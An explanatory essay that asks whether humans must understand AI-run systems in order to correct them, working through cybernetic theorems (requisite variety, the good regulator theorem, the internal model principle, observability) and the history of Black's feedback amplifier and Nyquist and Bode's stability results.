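# Does correcting a system require understanding it? Requisite variety, observability and human oversight of AI-run systems

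## The argument that correcting a system requires understanding it

A thermostat, which keeps a room near a chosen temperature, is the usual first example in two neighbouring fields. Cybernetics is the general study of regulation in machines, animals and organisations, and control theory is the mathematics engineers use to design automatic regulators. Both fields contain theorems about what a regulator must have to succeed. People often read those theorems as proof that nobody can correct a system without understanding it. On that reading, a society that lets artificial intelligence run its markets or power grids, and then loses track of how they work, has lost the ability to correct them. The reading mixes mathematics with other kinds of claims, and the thermostat example is enough to introduce the terms needed to separate them.

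### A room and its thermostat

Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, the opening chapter of an engineering textbook, describes a house on a day when the outside temperature stays at 50°F. The thermostat is set to 55°F until six in the morning, then to 65°F. The furnace turns on and supplies heat faster than the house loses it through the walls and roof, so the room warms to slightly above 65°F. The furnace then shuts off until the room cools to slightly below 65°F, and the cycle repeats for the rest of the day.

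The room is the *regulated system*, the thing somebody wants to keep within acceptable limits. The thermostat and furnace together are the *regulator*, which acts on the regulated system to keep it within those limits. A person or an institution can also be a regulator. The chosen 65°F is the *setpoint*. A *disturbance* is anything that would push the room out of its limits if the regulator did nothing, such as a cold wind or an open door. Even a perfect thermostat will not keep the room warm unless the furnace can produce more heat than the house loses on the worst day of the year.

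The *state* of a system is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determines what the system does next. Air temperature is only part of a room's state. Suppose two rooms are both at 65°F, but the furnace has been heating one for a week and the other for twenty minutes. The walls of the second room are still cold, so its air will cool much faster once the furnace stops. Wall temperature is therefore part of the state, although the thermostat does not measure it.

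A thermostat works by *feedback*, also called error control, which means that it acts on the measured difference between the actual result and the desired one. The textbook illustrates the benefit with a simplified car. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade takes off 5 mph. A driver who fixes the throttle for 65 mph on the flat will do 60 mph on a 1% hill. A cruise control could instead open the throttle by ten degrees for every mph by which the car falls short. If *r* is the desired speed, *w* the grade in percent and *y* the actual speed, then *y* = 10 × 10(*r* − *y*) − 5*w*, which rearranges to *y* = (100*r* − 5*w*)/101. The same hill now slows the car by only about 0.05 mph. However, the car settles at about 64.4 mph on level ground, because this rule opens the throttle only in proportion to the error, so some error has to remain.

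Feedback also acts only after something has gone wrong. *Anticipatory regulation* acts earlier, on the cause of a disturbance or on a forecast of it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, illustrate the difference with a cow. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production after the blood has cooled, which is feedback, or error control. But when ice-cold air blows past the cow, its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already sensed the cold. Conant and Ashby call error control "a primitive and demonstrably inferior method" because it can never remove the error completely.

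The effect of losing a regulator depends on the system it regulates. A house without a furnace drifts to the outdoor temperature and stays there. Small deviations die away, and engineers call such behaviour *stable*. A Segway, the two-wheeled vehicle that a rider steers by leaning, falls over as soon as its control system shuts down. Its tilt is an *unstable mode*, a pattern of deviation that grows unless something counteracts it. Feedback can also make a stable system unstable. For example, a public-address system squeals when its microphone picks up its own loudspeakers and the amplifier is turned up too far.

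### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. A regulator needs as much variety as the disturbances it must cancel, where *variety* is the number of distinguishable states or actions that something has.
2. A good regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates.
3. A regulator cannot correct a state that it cannot observe.
4. Humans are the regulators of the systems that AI runs.
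5. The model that premise 2 requires is human *comprehension*, a person's ability to explain and predict how the system behaves.

Therefore, humans who no longer understand AI-run systems cannot correct them.

Premises 1 to 3 are mathematical results, each with assumptions that the short wording leaves out. Premise 1 is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist and cybernetician W. Ross Ashby proved in the 1950s. For example, a thermostat that can only switch a furnace on or off can handle cold and mild nights, but it cannot cool the house in a heat wave. Improving the thermostat's logic would not change that without an air conditioner for it to control. The law assumes that different disturbances require different responses. That assumption does not hold where a thick wall absorbs a gust of wind, because nobody has to choose a response.

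Premise 2 comes from Conant and Ashby's 1970 theorem. Writers usually quote it as worded in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models*, by which every good regulator of a system "must be (contain) a model of that system". The proof covers only the simplest of the best possible regulators, a narrower class than "good" suggests. A *model* here is structure in the regulator that corresponds to the regulated system or its disturbances, whether or not the regulator is aware of it.

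Premise 3 draws on the theory of observability. Rutgers' *Controllability and Observability*, a set of lecture notes, credits Rudolf Kalman with introducing the concept in 1960 and loosely describes it as the condition for seeing what goes on inside a system. More exactly, a system is *observable* if an observer can work out its whole state from its inputs and measured outputs over time. A single thermostat reading doesn't show that the walls are cold, but a series of readings does, because air between cold walls cools faster. Even a long series of living-room readings would not show the temperature of a back bedroom that exchanges no heat with the living room.

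Kalman (1963) proved in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* that for linear systems, those in which effects add up and grow in proportion to their causes, the relation between inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that an observer can reconstruct and that the inputs can influence. Gilbert (1963) described the remainder as modes of behaviour that nobody can ascertain from the available outputs. Both results concern what measurements can reveal, so deriving premise 3 from them also requires assuming that the regulator acts on its measurements and that the hidden deviation does not fade unaided. If the back bedroom merely settles a few degrees lower, no one needs to correct anything, but a smouldering mattress behind the same door would need correction.

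Premise 4 is an empirical claim that could be true of one AI-run system and false of another. To check it, we have to find out who takes the measurements, who decides and who acts. In the house, the thermostat regulates the room, and the householder at most regulates the thermostat, perhaps adjusting it twice a year. A bank employee who approves each trade that an AI system proposes is part of what regulates that trading. A director who sees quarterly totals is much less directly involved, roughly like the householder.

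Human control may not require humans to regulate the AI directly. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Under that definition, they argue, humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. They also argue that control exists at different levels, so people can lose it over a detail and still have it over the larger outcome. Anyone who accepts this has to restate premise 4 to specify what humans regulate and at what level.

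The remaining premise, premise 5, is an interpretation. The theorem behind premise 2 requires a correspondence between the regulator and what it regulates, but not comprehension. Conant and Ashby allow that the model may have arisen as the regulator improved, without anyone building it on purpose. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant in flight, and the regulator consists of variables in the hunter's brain. Many people who shoot well could not explain how far ahead of the bird they aim, or why.

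A defender of premise 5 can reply that practised skill covers only situations that resemble the practice. On this view, people want a human to step in when a system has done something new, and the human then has no relevant practice and must reason from some account of how the system works. The disagreement is over how often correction involves unfamiliar situations, and whether someone can handle them by simpler means, such as a switch. If premise 5 fails, premises 1 to 4 still support the weaker conclusion that a suitable model has to exist somewhere in the arrangement.

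### Where the understanding may sit

Understanding of a system can be built into the device or held by its designer or the person who oversees it, and it may be present in any one of the three when it is absent from the others.

In an ordinary heating system, the designer has most of the understanding, having estimated the heat loss on the worst day and knowing that the thermostat should not hang near the fireplace. The device itself contains only a setpoint, a sensor, and a rule for switching on and off. The householder may know only how to use the dial. Some newer thermostats have a motion detector and learn from experience when people will be at home and how warm they will want the house, which the Pearson textbook classes as machine learning. The device stores the resulting schedule, which the designer did not write and the householder may never have looked at.

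The same textbook repeats a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was told to keep a certain temperature reading below 300°. During an inspection, the supervisor noticed that the batch was dangerously hot and found the worker holding the thermometer under a cold tap to bring the reading down. Both escaped just before the explosion. The story may not be true, but it illustrates the difference between the designer's understanding and the overseer's. Whoever wrote the instruction knew why the temperature mattered. The worker had the instrument, the limit and the authority to act, but did not know what the number meant. The supervisor did know, but arrived too late to prevent the explosion.

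So the argument's conclusion about "humans who no longer understand" is ambiguous, because it doesn't specify which humans. An overseer who doesn't understand the device at all may be able to call a designer who understands it well. How much this helps depends on whether the designer can be reached before the damage is done and knows what the device has learned since it left the factory.

### What "correct" can mean

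The word covers at least four different acts, and they ask for different kinds of knowledge.

A person can *stop* a system without understanding how it works. A householder who turns off a furnace at the breaker needs only a working switch and a reason to use it. The consequences depend on the system, since a house cools over hours while a Segway drops its rider at once.

A person can correct a system by returning it to a known state. For example, if a child turns a thermostat up to 85°F, a parent can turn it back to 65°F. The parent needs a record of a setting that worked, a way to restore it, and conditions similar enough that it still works.

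*Repairing the cause* requires more understanding. One of the textbook's authors renovated his kitchen and put the new ovens against the wall that has the thermostat on its other side. When dinner is in the oven on a cold day, the heat reaches the thermostat, and his study gets cold unless someone resets it. Resetting the thermostat relieves the symptom each time. Moving it would fix the problem, but someone first has to trace the cold study to a hot oven two rooms away, which is comprehension in the sense of premise 5.

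Finally, people can *choose a better goal*. The family may decide that the study matters more than the living room, or that 65°F burns too much fuel. Premises 1 to 3 have no bearing on that choice, because the mathematics starts from a fixed goal. Chin and colleagues, though, count setting and resetting goals as part of control. "Cannot correct them" therefore combines four claims, and someone could accept the argument for repair while rejecting it for stopping.

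Cases from engineering, medicine, finance and government test the argument under different conditions. The feedback amplifier and the X-15 rocket plane's autopilot concern how accurate a model the device needs, and the blackouts of 2003 and 2025 concern what operators can see. The drug thalidomide caused harm that nobody could undo, and in the Flash Crash of 2010 errors grew faster than people could respond. Volkswagen's emissions tests raise the question of whether people can trust indicators, and the Federal Reserve is an example of steering an economy with a poor model of it. Chile's Cybersyn project and New Zealand's inflation target concern who chooses the goal. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the regulated system was itself a population of AI agents.

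## The theorem that every good regulator must be a model

When Conant and Ashby wrote the paper behind premise 2, people who had to regulate something complicated, such as the air traffic around New York, often began by building a model of it, without knowing whether they needed one. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that a model was necessary. Their proof is short enough to follow in full, and it establishes much less than the paper's title claims.

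### The theorem and its proof

Let *S* be the set of events in the regulated system, *R* the set of actions open to the regulator, and *Z* the set of outcomes. Each event *s* has a fixed probability, and the event and the regulator's action *r* together determine the outcome, *z* = ψ(*r*, *s*). A regulator is then a table of the probabilities *p*(*r*|*s*) that it takes action *r* when event *s* occurs.

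Conant and Ashby compare regulators by the *entropy* of the outcomes, *H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*). Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes spread more evenly over more possibilities. They prefer it to the average distance from a target because it also applies to outcomes without a numerical scale, such as the species of fish in a trawl. A regulator is *optimal* if no other regulator achieves a lower entropy.

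The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator follows a mapping *h* from *S* to *R*, so it takes the same action, *h*(*s*), whenever event *s* occurs. The regulator is a "model" of the system only in the sense that its actions are the system's events "as seen through a mapping".

For example, suppose a house has a heater and an air conditioner, and cold, mild and hot days are equally likely. The outcomes are as follows.

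| Weather | Heat | Off | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | comfortable | cold | freezing |
| Mild | hot | comfortable | cold |
| Hot | sweltering | hot | comfortable |

If the equipment stays off, the house is cold, comfortable or hot with equal probability, and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If a regulator responds correctly on mild and hot days but tosses a coin on cold days to decide whether to heat, the house is on average comfortable five days in six and cold one day in six, and the entropy is about 0.65 bits. Heating on every cold day reduces the entropy to zero.

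The first half of the proof, its lemma, generalises that last step. Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event with two actions that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from the action whose outcome is rarer overall to the other action makes the outcomes' frequencies more unequal, which always lowers entropy. (If the outcomes are equally frequent, a shift in either direction works.) An optimal regulator cannot be improved this way, so all the actions it ever takes in response to a given event must lead to the same outcome.

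Several actions may still remain for one event, provided they all lead to that outcome. The second half of the proof keeps one action for each event and drops the rest, which doesn't change the outcomes. The resulting assignment of one action to each event is the mapping *h*.

In the house, *h* pairs cold with heating, mild with off, and hot with cooling. Someone who could see only the control panel could tell what the weather was outside, so the panel carries the full 1.58 bits about the weather. It is natural to call this a crude model.

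In a deep cellar that the weather does not reach, leaving the same equipment off gives the same temperature every day, so the entropy is zero. The mapping *h* pairs cold, mild and hot days alike with "off", and the theorem still holds. The regulator meets the definition of a model even though its panel no longer carries any information about the weather.

### The gap between the title and the proof

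In the cellar, a heater that runs all the time is just as optimal as one that never runs, because the temperature is just as constant. Entropy measures how predictable outcomes are, not whether anybody wants them. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, suggests, charitably, that Conant and Ashby may have thought that keeping the outcome within a narrow range was the hard part and that where the range lies was a matter of choice. That seems reasonable for a thermostat, but it means that the theorem also covers a regulator that reliably holds a system in a terrible state.

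The word "every" in the title is also too strong. Conant and Ashby acknowledge in their comments on the proof that some optimal regulators are not models, and call these "unnecessarily complex". Suppose a house is so well insulated that on mild days it is comfortable whether or not the heater runs. A thermostat that tosses a coin on mild days is then optimal, but no mapping from weather to action describes it. It is unnecessarily complex only in that its action is partly random. Thobani adds that it may be easier to build than one without randomness, since removing all the noise from a device can take extra work. "Simplest" in the paper therefore means least random, which is not how an engineer would normally use the word.

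Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make the same point and note that the mathematician John Baez and the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth had raised it in blog posts in 2016 and 2021. The proof also compares all possible tables *p*(*r*|*s*), so it treats the regulator as if it could see *S* perfectly. A thermostat that cannot tell a cold day from a mild one cannot use all those tables. The theorem therefore gives little guidance when somebody has to act on a system that they can see only in part, which is the situation in which people most often cite it.

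The most damaging objection is that the theorem relies on a very weak definition of a model. Conant and Ashby knew that models were hard to define. They move by small steps from a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral to relief maps, subway maps and purely mathematical correspondences, without finding a point where things stop being models. They also remark that one could seemingly prove almost any claim about models by adjusting the definitions. Thobani illustrates the weakness of their definition with a golfer who keeps the putter fixed at 63 degrees. The ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the putter's angle. Because a constant is a function of anything, the angle is a function of the hole's position, so the putter meets the theorem's definition of a model of where the hole is.

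The weak definition becomes a problem when writers cite the theorem in support of stronger claims. Thobani traces citations in psychology, neuroscience and robotics, and finds writers using the theorem to argue that brains need internal models for imagining possible futures. A putter at a fixed angle is a model under the weak definition, but it cannot be used to imagine possible futures. The argument about AI oversight involves a similar jump, from a model in the weak sense to the understanding that a human supervisor needs.

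### A repair: little memory and many tasks

Wentworth also worked out conditions under which a regulator does have to contain a model. His regulator first receives data *X* and stores a summary *M*. Later, when *X* is no longer available, it receives *Y*, which determines its task, and must act on *M* and *Y* alone.

Someone hears a weather forecast in the evening and leaves a note for a colleague. If the colleague only has to decide whether to heat the house, one word is enough, and the note can be the same for forecasts of 20°F and 40°F. If the colleague might also have to decide whether to drain the outdoor pipes, the note has to be different for the two forecasts, because only 20°F is below freezing. Each additional kind of task requires more distinctions in the note.

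Wentworth assumes there are enough tasks that any two different probability distributions over the system's states call for different actions in at least one task. The note then has to distinguish every pair of forecasts that imply different probabilities for tomorrow's weather. He also assumes that the note contains no more information than necessary, so it omits details such as which station broadcast the forecast. Together, these assumptions make *M* equivalent to *P*(*S*|*X*), the probabilities of the system's states given the data. This is much closer to what people usually mean by a model.

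The result depends on both assumptions. With a single task, the summary can shrink to one word or to nothing. With unlimited memory, the note could be a recording of the whole broadcast, made without anyone working out what it implied. The proof also requires the regulator to act optimally on every task. A trained neural network roughly fits the pattern, with the training data as *X*, the network's numerical settings as *M* and a new input as *Y*. But real networks are neither exactly optimal nor as compact as possible, so the result makes it plausible that they contain models of their surroundings without proving it for any particular network.

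### The internal model principle

Control engineers have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham published in the mid-1970s. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) explains, the principle separates the *plant*, the equipment or process under control, from the *exosystem*, the process that generates the disturbances and any changes of setpoint. Suppose a designer wants the error to vanish in the long run for every disturbance the exosystem can generate, even if the plant differs somewhat from its specification. If the plant and exosystem are linear and their rules do not change over time, the regulator must contain a copy of the exosystem's dynamics.

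The regulator needs a copy only of whatever generates the disturbance, not of the whole regulated system. The principle requires only that the plant be *stabilizable* and *detectable*, meaning that any part of the plant's state that the regulator cannot influence, or that cannot be determined from the regulator's measurements, must decay by itself.

The cruise control example can illustrate the principle. With *u* for the throttle angle, the car's speed is *y* = 10*u* − 5*w*. Instead of the proportional rule, which always left some error, consider one that changes the throttle every second by a fraction of the error:

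*u*(next) = *u*(now) + 0.05 × (*r* − *y*)

On level ground at the desired 65 mph, the throttle stands at 6.5 degrees. When the car reaches a 1% hill, its speed drops to 60 mph. The rule then halves the error each second, bringing the speed to 62.5 mph, then 63.75 and so on, until the throttle settles at 7 degrees and the car is back at 65 mph. Engineers call this *integral action* because the throttle setting is a running total of past errors.

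The extra half degree of throttle is the regulator's only record of the hill. A hill of constant grade follows the rule that the next value equals the present one. Once the error is zero, the throttle follows the same rule, and in this sense the regulator contains a copy of the disturbance's dynamics. It contains no copy of the car, so if a worn engine gives only 8 mph per degree instead of 10, the error shrinks by 40% a second instead of 50% but still goes to zero. The designer does need a rough idea of the engine, though. If the engine gave more than 40 mph per degree, each correction would overshoot by more than the original error, and the car's speed would swing further above and below the target each time.

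An integrator also fails if it models the wrong kind of disturbance. On a hill that steepens by a tenth of a percentage point every second, the same rule leaves the car permanently 1 mph too slow, because the integrator models a constant disturbance and the slope keeps increasing. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls in a regular wave, the regulator needs an internal oscillator with the same frequency.

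All of this applies to exact regulation. Ruffini points out that an ordinary on/off thermostat contains no integrator, which is why it never holds the temperature exactly. The principle does not show that an internal copy is necessary to keep a bank or a power grid within acceptable limits rather than at a precise value. Engineers have extended the principle to nonlinear systems, but only under further conditions, and the guarantees often hold only near the intended operating point.

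In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) examine the assumptions needed for a more abstract version of the principle, one without linearity. They assume that the environment affects the plant but nothing affects the environment. They also assume that the regulator succeeds, meaning that the whole system of environment, plant and regulator eventually enters a set of target states and stays there, and that the regulator then runs without responding to the plant. From these assumptions they prove that the settled regulator models the whole system, itself included, in the sense that its states are a coarser version of the system's states and change in step with them. To reach the traditional conclusion, that the regulator models the environment, they also need to assume that each state of the environment goes with exactly one state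 of everything else.

Baltieri and colleagues call this last assumption strong and hard to motivate in practice. They also question whether a successful regulator stops responding to the plant. The regulator has to keep reacting if random noise keeps pushing the system towards the edge of its permitted range, as happens in most systems that people worry about.

Thobani argues that even this version admits things that nobody would call models, such as the suspension spring of a bicycle riding over ground that gradually levels out. The spring's length corresponds exactly to the height of the ground under the wheel, and with suitable definitions the set-up meets all the conditions of the abstract principle. Yet the spring's length cannot be used to predict the ground ahead, because it carries information about the ground only while the ground is pressing on the spring. Requiring the regulator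 to keep matching the environment while cut off from it would exclude the spring, but not Thobani's second example, a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. The first wave either throws the rock up the beach or drags it to the seabed, and radioactive decay inside the rock serves as a clock. The rock's position and the clock reading together determine the height of every later wave, so a mathematician can group the rock's states to match the waves, even though the rock does nothing with this correspondence. Thobani proposes that a genuine model has to make predictions that someone or something uses to succeed at a task.

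If use is part of the definition of a model, as he proposes, the mathematics of correspondences cannot by itself prove that a regulator has one. Someone also has to examine how the regulator works.

### New theorems from 2025

Virgo and colleagues accept that the definition is permissive and build a theorem on it. They consider a regulator and an environment that change in discrete steps without randomness, along with a set of "good" combined states. The regulator is good if this set has a non-empty subset that the pair never leaves once in it. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they do not require the regulator to observe the whole environment.

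For example, suppose a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25°C. The room warms by one degree a minute when the heater is on and cools by one degree a minute when it is off. The thermostat switches the heater on when the temperature falls to 20 and off when it rises to 24. Once this cycle is under way, the heater is on only at temperatures from 20 to 23 and off only at temperatures from 21 to 24. An observer can therefore treat "on" and "off" as beliefs that the temperature is in the corresponding range. These attributed beliefs change consistently as the thermostat takes readings, although they discard most of the detail, and they always imply that the room is within its limits.

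Virgo and colleagues prove that a regulator is good by their definition if and only if such an interpretation is available. They acknowledge that the interpretation can be trivial. A doorstop has only one state, so an observer can attribute only one belief to it, which is that the door is in one of the positions where the doorstop works, and that belief never changes. They contrast this with a detective who eliminates suspects one by one, whose attributed beliefs would track real knowledge of the case. Conant and Ashby had concluded that designers must begin by building a model, but Virgo and colleagues explicitly decline to draw that conclusion from their own theorem.

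Ruffini takes a different approach and asks how much information a regulator shares with the world around it. He treats the world *W* and the regulator *R* as computer programs that run together for a fixed time. The complexity *K* of any string of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A regulator is good if it makes the record of what happened simpler than it would have been with the regulator off, and the gap Δ is the difference between the two complexities. The shared information is *M*(*W*:*R*) = *K*(*W*) + *K*(*R*) − *K*(*W*,*R*), the saving from describing the world and the regulator together instead of separately. His main result is an upper limit on the probability of any particular pair of programs, given the record *x* and the complexity of the record with the regulator off:

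*P*(*W*,*R* | *x*) ≤ *C* × 2^*M*(*W*:*R*) × 2^(−Δ)

*C* is a constant, and the limit halves for each bit by which the shared information falls short of the gap. When a thermostat turns a complicated temperature record into a very simple one, the result is hard to explain if the thermostat shares no information with the house.

The theorem does not require linearity or exact regulation, but its probabilities come from a rule that gives shorter programs more weight in advance, and its conclusion depends on how good that rule is. No algorithm can compute *K* in general, so in practice one has to estimate it with a file compressor. The inequality also applies to only one pair of programs at a time, so it does not by itself support Ruffini's further claim that all the pairs with little shared information are improbable even when taken together. The probabilities of a very large number of individually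 improbable pairs can add up to a substantial total. As with entropy, a simple record need not be a desirable one, since a regulator that burned the house down would produce a very simple temperature record afterwards.

Some machine learning researchers start from systems that already perform well and try to recover models from them. Virgo and colleagues relate their theorem to work by Richens and colleagues (2025) on extracting world models from agents trained on multiple tasks. Wentworth's repair also relied on variety of tasks, and that variety gives some reason to expect a general-purpose AI system to contain more of a model than a thermostat does.

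### Who has to understand the model

None of these theorems requires anyone to understand the model. In the car, the model of the hill is half a degree of throttle, and the driver does not need to know it is there. In Wentworth's repair, the stored summary must distinguish the right situations, but it can do so in any code, including one that no human can read. Virgo and colleagues give an observer a central part in their theory, but the thermostat keeps the room warm whether or not anyone interprets it.

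Designing a regulator deliberately usually requires some understanding. An engineer who chooses integral action assumes that disturbances will stay roughly constant, and has to know enough about roads to assume that. But a trained AI system develops by gradual improvement, without anyone designing a model into it. If such a system regulates a power grid well, and if one of the stronger theorems applies, the model that premise 2 requires may be inside the AI system. The people who supervise it could lack that model entirely without contradicting the mathematics, so premise 5, that the model has to be human comprehension, needs separate support.

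## The feedback amplifier: accuracy without an accurate model

In the 1920s, long-distance telephone calls had to pass through a chain of amplifiers because the signal faded along the wire. The amplifiers used vacuum tubes, whose *gain*, the ratio of output to input, drifted with the supply voltage, the temperature and the age of the tube (Kline, 1993, *Harold Black and the Negative-Feedback Amplifier*). The tubes also distorted the signal, because their output was not exactly proportional to their input. When one line carried several calls at different frequencies, the distortion made the calls interfere with one another.

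These faults were small in one repeater but accumulated along the line. In a 1977 interview, ETHW's *Oral-History:Harold S. Black*, Harold Black recalled learning in 1921 that a thousand repeaters in a row would produce a thousand times the distortion of one. He was then an engineer at the company whose research branch became Bell Labs. He first looked for a better valve, but after months of work with a valve designer he concluded that nobody could make one accurate enough.

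His next attempt, which Kline describes, was the *feedforward* amplifier. It scaled the output down to the size of the input and subtracted the input, which left only the distortion. A second amplifier enlarged the distortion so that the circuit could subtract it from the output. The method needed precise balances that were hard to maintain, and the correction was only as accurate as the designer's knowledge of the second amplifier, whose valves also drifted. If its gain drifted by 10%, for example, a tenth of the distortion stayed in the signal.

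### Giving up gain

On 2 August 1927, Black thought of a different circuit on the ferry to work and sketched it on a blank page of his newspaper. The amplifier would have far more gain than the line needed and would feed a fraction of its output back to the input to oppose the incoming signal.

Let *x* be the incoming voltage, *y* the output, *A* the gain of the valves and β the fraction returned. The valves then receive *x* − β*y* instead of *x*, so *y* = *A*(*x* − β*y*). Collecting the terms in *y* gives the gain of the whole circuit:

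*G* = *y*/*x* = *A*/(1 + *A*β)

Suppose β is 0.01 and *A* is 100,000. Then *G* is 100,000/1,001, or 99.90. If the valves deteriorate until *A* is only 50,000, *G* is 50,000/501, or 99.80. Halving the valves' gain therefore reduces the circuit's gain by only a tenth of one per cent. The trade-off is that the circuit multiplies a signal by only about 100, when its valves could multiply it by 100,000 without feedback.

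*Stabilized Feedback Amplifiers* (Black, 1934) reports that giving up 40 decibels (dB) of gain, where every 20 dB is a tenfold change in voltage, made the amplifier much steadier. When the supply rose from 240 to 260 volts, its gain changed by less than 0.01 dB, against about 0.7 dB for a conventional amplifier of similar size. The unwanted frequencies from distortion were 75 dB below the signal instead of 35 dB.

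Engineers then ran seventy of these amplifiers in series at Morristown, New Jersey. If seventy conventional amplifiers each drifted by 0.7 dB in the same direction, the voltage at the far end would change by a factor of about 280. If each drifted by less than 0.01 dB, it would change by less than 9%.

The method works because *G* can also be written as 1/(1/*A* + β). When *A* is very large, 1/*A* is negligible and *G* is close to 1/β. The feedback path that sets β can consist of a few resistors, which are far steadier than valves. But an error in that path reaches the output almost in full. If β is 0.011 instead of 0.01, *G* falls from 99.9 to 90.8. So the designer needs an accurate model of the feedback path, but to make the overall gain accurate, they only need to know that the valves' gain will stay above some minimum.

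The amplifier also corrects faults without anyone having to diagnose them. Black told his interviewer that he treated anything in the output that was not a copy of the input as distortion, whatever its cause. The circuit reduces the effects of a worn valve and a weak battery without distinguishing between them. It cannot remove noise that arrives with the incoming signal, because it can only compare the output with the input.

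### A heater of unknown power

Black's circuit still leaves a small error, since its gain is 99.9 where the designer might want 100. Integral action, the rule that returned the car to exactly 65 mph on the hill, can remove a constant error completely, even if the person setting up the regulator knows very little about the equipment.

Suppose a caretaker wants to keep a workshop at 20°C. The heater has a dial from 0 to 100, and nobody knows how powerful the heater is or how fast the building loses heat. Every hour the caretaker turns the dial up two points for each degree the room is too cold, or down two points for each degree it is too warm. In fact it is 5°C outside, each point on the dial adds 0.2°C, and the temperature settles within the hour. With the dial at 50, the room is at 15°C. The caretaker moves the dial to 60, which gives 17°C, then to 66, which gives 18.2°C, and so on until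 the dial reaches 75 and the room 20°C.

If the heater later loses a fifth of its power, the room drops to 17°C. The same rule gradually raises the dial to about 94 and the room returns to 20°C, even if the caretaker doesn't know whether the heater has weakened or somebody has left a window open. The rule keeps moving the dial whenever there is an error, so if the dial settles anywhere between its end stops, the error is zero.

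Whoever chose the rule did need to know that turning the dial up makes the room warmer. If the dial worked backwards, each correction would increase the error by 40%, from 5 degrees to 7 and then 9.8, unless the caretaker could find out by experiment which way to turn it.

The heater must also be strong enough. If the temperature outside falls to −5°C, the original heater would need a setting of 125, and at its maximum of 100 it leaves the room at 15°C. An automatic regulator with the same rule would add ten points an hour to its running total of past errors. When the weather improved, the heater would stay fully on, overheating the room, until the total came down. Engineers call this *windup* and prevent it by limiting the total.

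If the thermometer reads two degrees too high, the rule cannot correct the error. It will hold the room at 18°C while the thermometer shows 20°C. Feedback makes the measurement agree with the target whether or not the measurement is accurate, so the thermometer matters for the same reason as β in the amplifier.

Finally, the delay must be limited. If the caretaker works from four-hour-old readings, the same two-point rule makes the temperature swing more and more widely.

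### Feedback that arrives half a cycle late

Delay caused Black more trouble than drift did. Kline recounts that Black's amplifiers kept breaking into oscillation, which telephone engineers called *singing*. In 1928 Harry Nyquist, a physicist at AT&T, began to work out when this would happen. His *Regeneration Theory* (1932) gives the condition a feedback loop must meet to be stable.

If a feedback loop takes a thousandth of a second to return a signal, a tone of 500 cycles per second comes back half a cycle late, because each cycle lasts two thousandths of a second. The returned signal is at a trough when the incoming tone is at a crest. The circuit subtracts the trough, which raises the crest, so feedback that should oppose the tone reinforces it.

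If the loop returns half the tone's strength on each trip, the trips add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the tone at most doubles. If it returns 1.2 times the strength, the trips add 1.2, 1.44, 1.73 and so on, and the tone grows until the amplifier overloads. This can happen when nobody is speaking, because even faint background noise contains a little of that tone.

Nyquist's condition covers every frequency. For each one, the engineer plots a point on a graph. The point's distance from the centre shows how much of the signal returns, and its direction shows how late the signal is. Joined together, the points form a curve, and the loop is stable if the curve does not enclose the point for a signal that returns at its original strength and in step with the original. If the lag keeps growing as the frequency rises, the engineer only needs to check that the returned signal is weaker than the original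 at every frequency where the two are in step.

A loop can therefore return a signal many times stronger than the original and still be stable, provided the returned signal opposes the original. Nyquist points out that a circuit takes time to respond. Adding up the signal's trips around the loop as though each were instantaneous neglects this time, and gives a sum that grows without limit (1 − 100 + 10,000 and so on). In one of his examples, a disturbance would fade as *e*^(−α*t*) without feedback. Opposing feedback of strength *B* makes it fade as *e*^(−(α + *B*)*t*), so stronger feedback makes it fade faster.

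Engineers can apply the condition without a theory of every component. The *Nyquist criterion* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics notes that when the equations for some parts are unknown, they can open the loop, feed in tones of different frequencies and measure what comes back.

However, the measurements have to cover a very wide range of frequencies. *Relations Between Attenuation and Phase in Feedback Amplifier Design* (Bode, 1940) shows that a steeper fall in gain brings a larger lag, so the gain has to fall gradually above the frequencies that the telephone line uses. With ordinary safety margins, an amplifier with 30 dB of feedback needs controlled behaviour over a band at least 16 times as wide as the one it serves. For 60 dB, the factor is more than 100. Some loops are also stable only while their gain stays high, and may start to sing as the valves age, so designers usually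 avoid them. With feedback, the designer doesn't need to know the valves' exact gain at useful frequencies, but still has to know how the loop behaves far outside that range.

### Bode's integral

Hendrik Bode, a mathematician at Bell Labs, also found a limit on what feedback can achieve across all frequencies together. Let *S* be the factor by which feedback multiplies errors at a given frequency, ω. Where *S* is 0.1, feedback removes nine-tenths of the error, and where *S* is 2, it doubles the error. If the loop's response dies away fast enough at high frequencies, as it does in real equipment, then for a system with no unstable modes

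∫ ln|*S*(ω)| dω = 0,

with the integral running over all frequencies from zero upwards. Reductions in error count as negative and increases as positive, so every reduction at some frequencies requires an increase at others. If there are unstable modes, the total is π times the sum of their growth rates instead of zero.

Suppose a designer wants to cut errors to a tenth at frequencies from 0 to 1 radian per second (about a sixth of a cycle per second), and can let them increase only between 1 and 5. The reduction contributes ln 0.1 = −2.30, so the upper range must contribute +2.30. Spreading that evenly across the upper range makes errors there 1.78 times as large. If the system also has an unstable mode that grows at a rate of 1 per second, the upper range must contribute 2.30 + 3.14, and errors there become 3.9 times as large.

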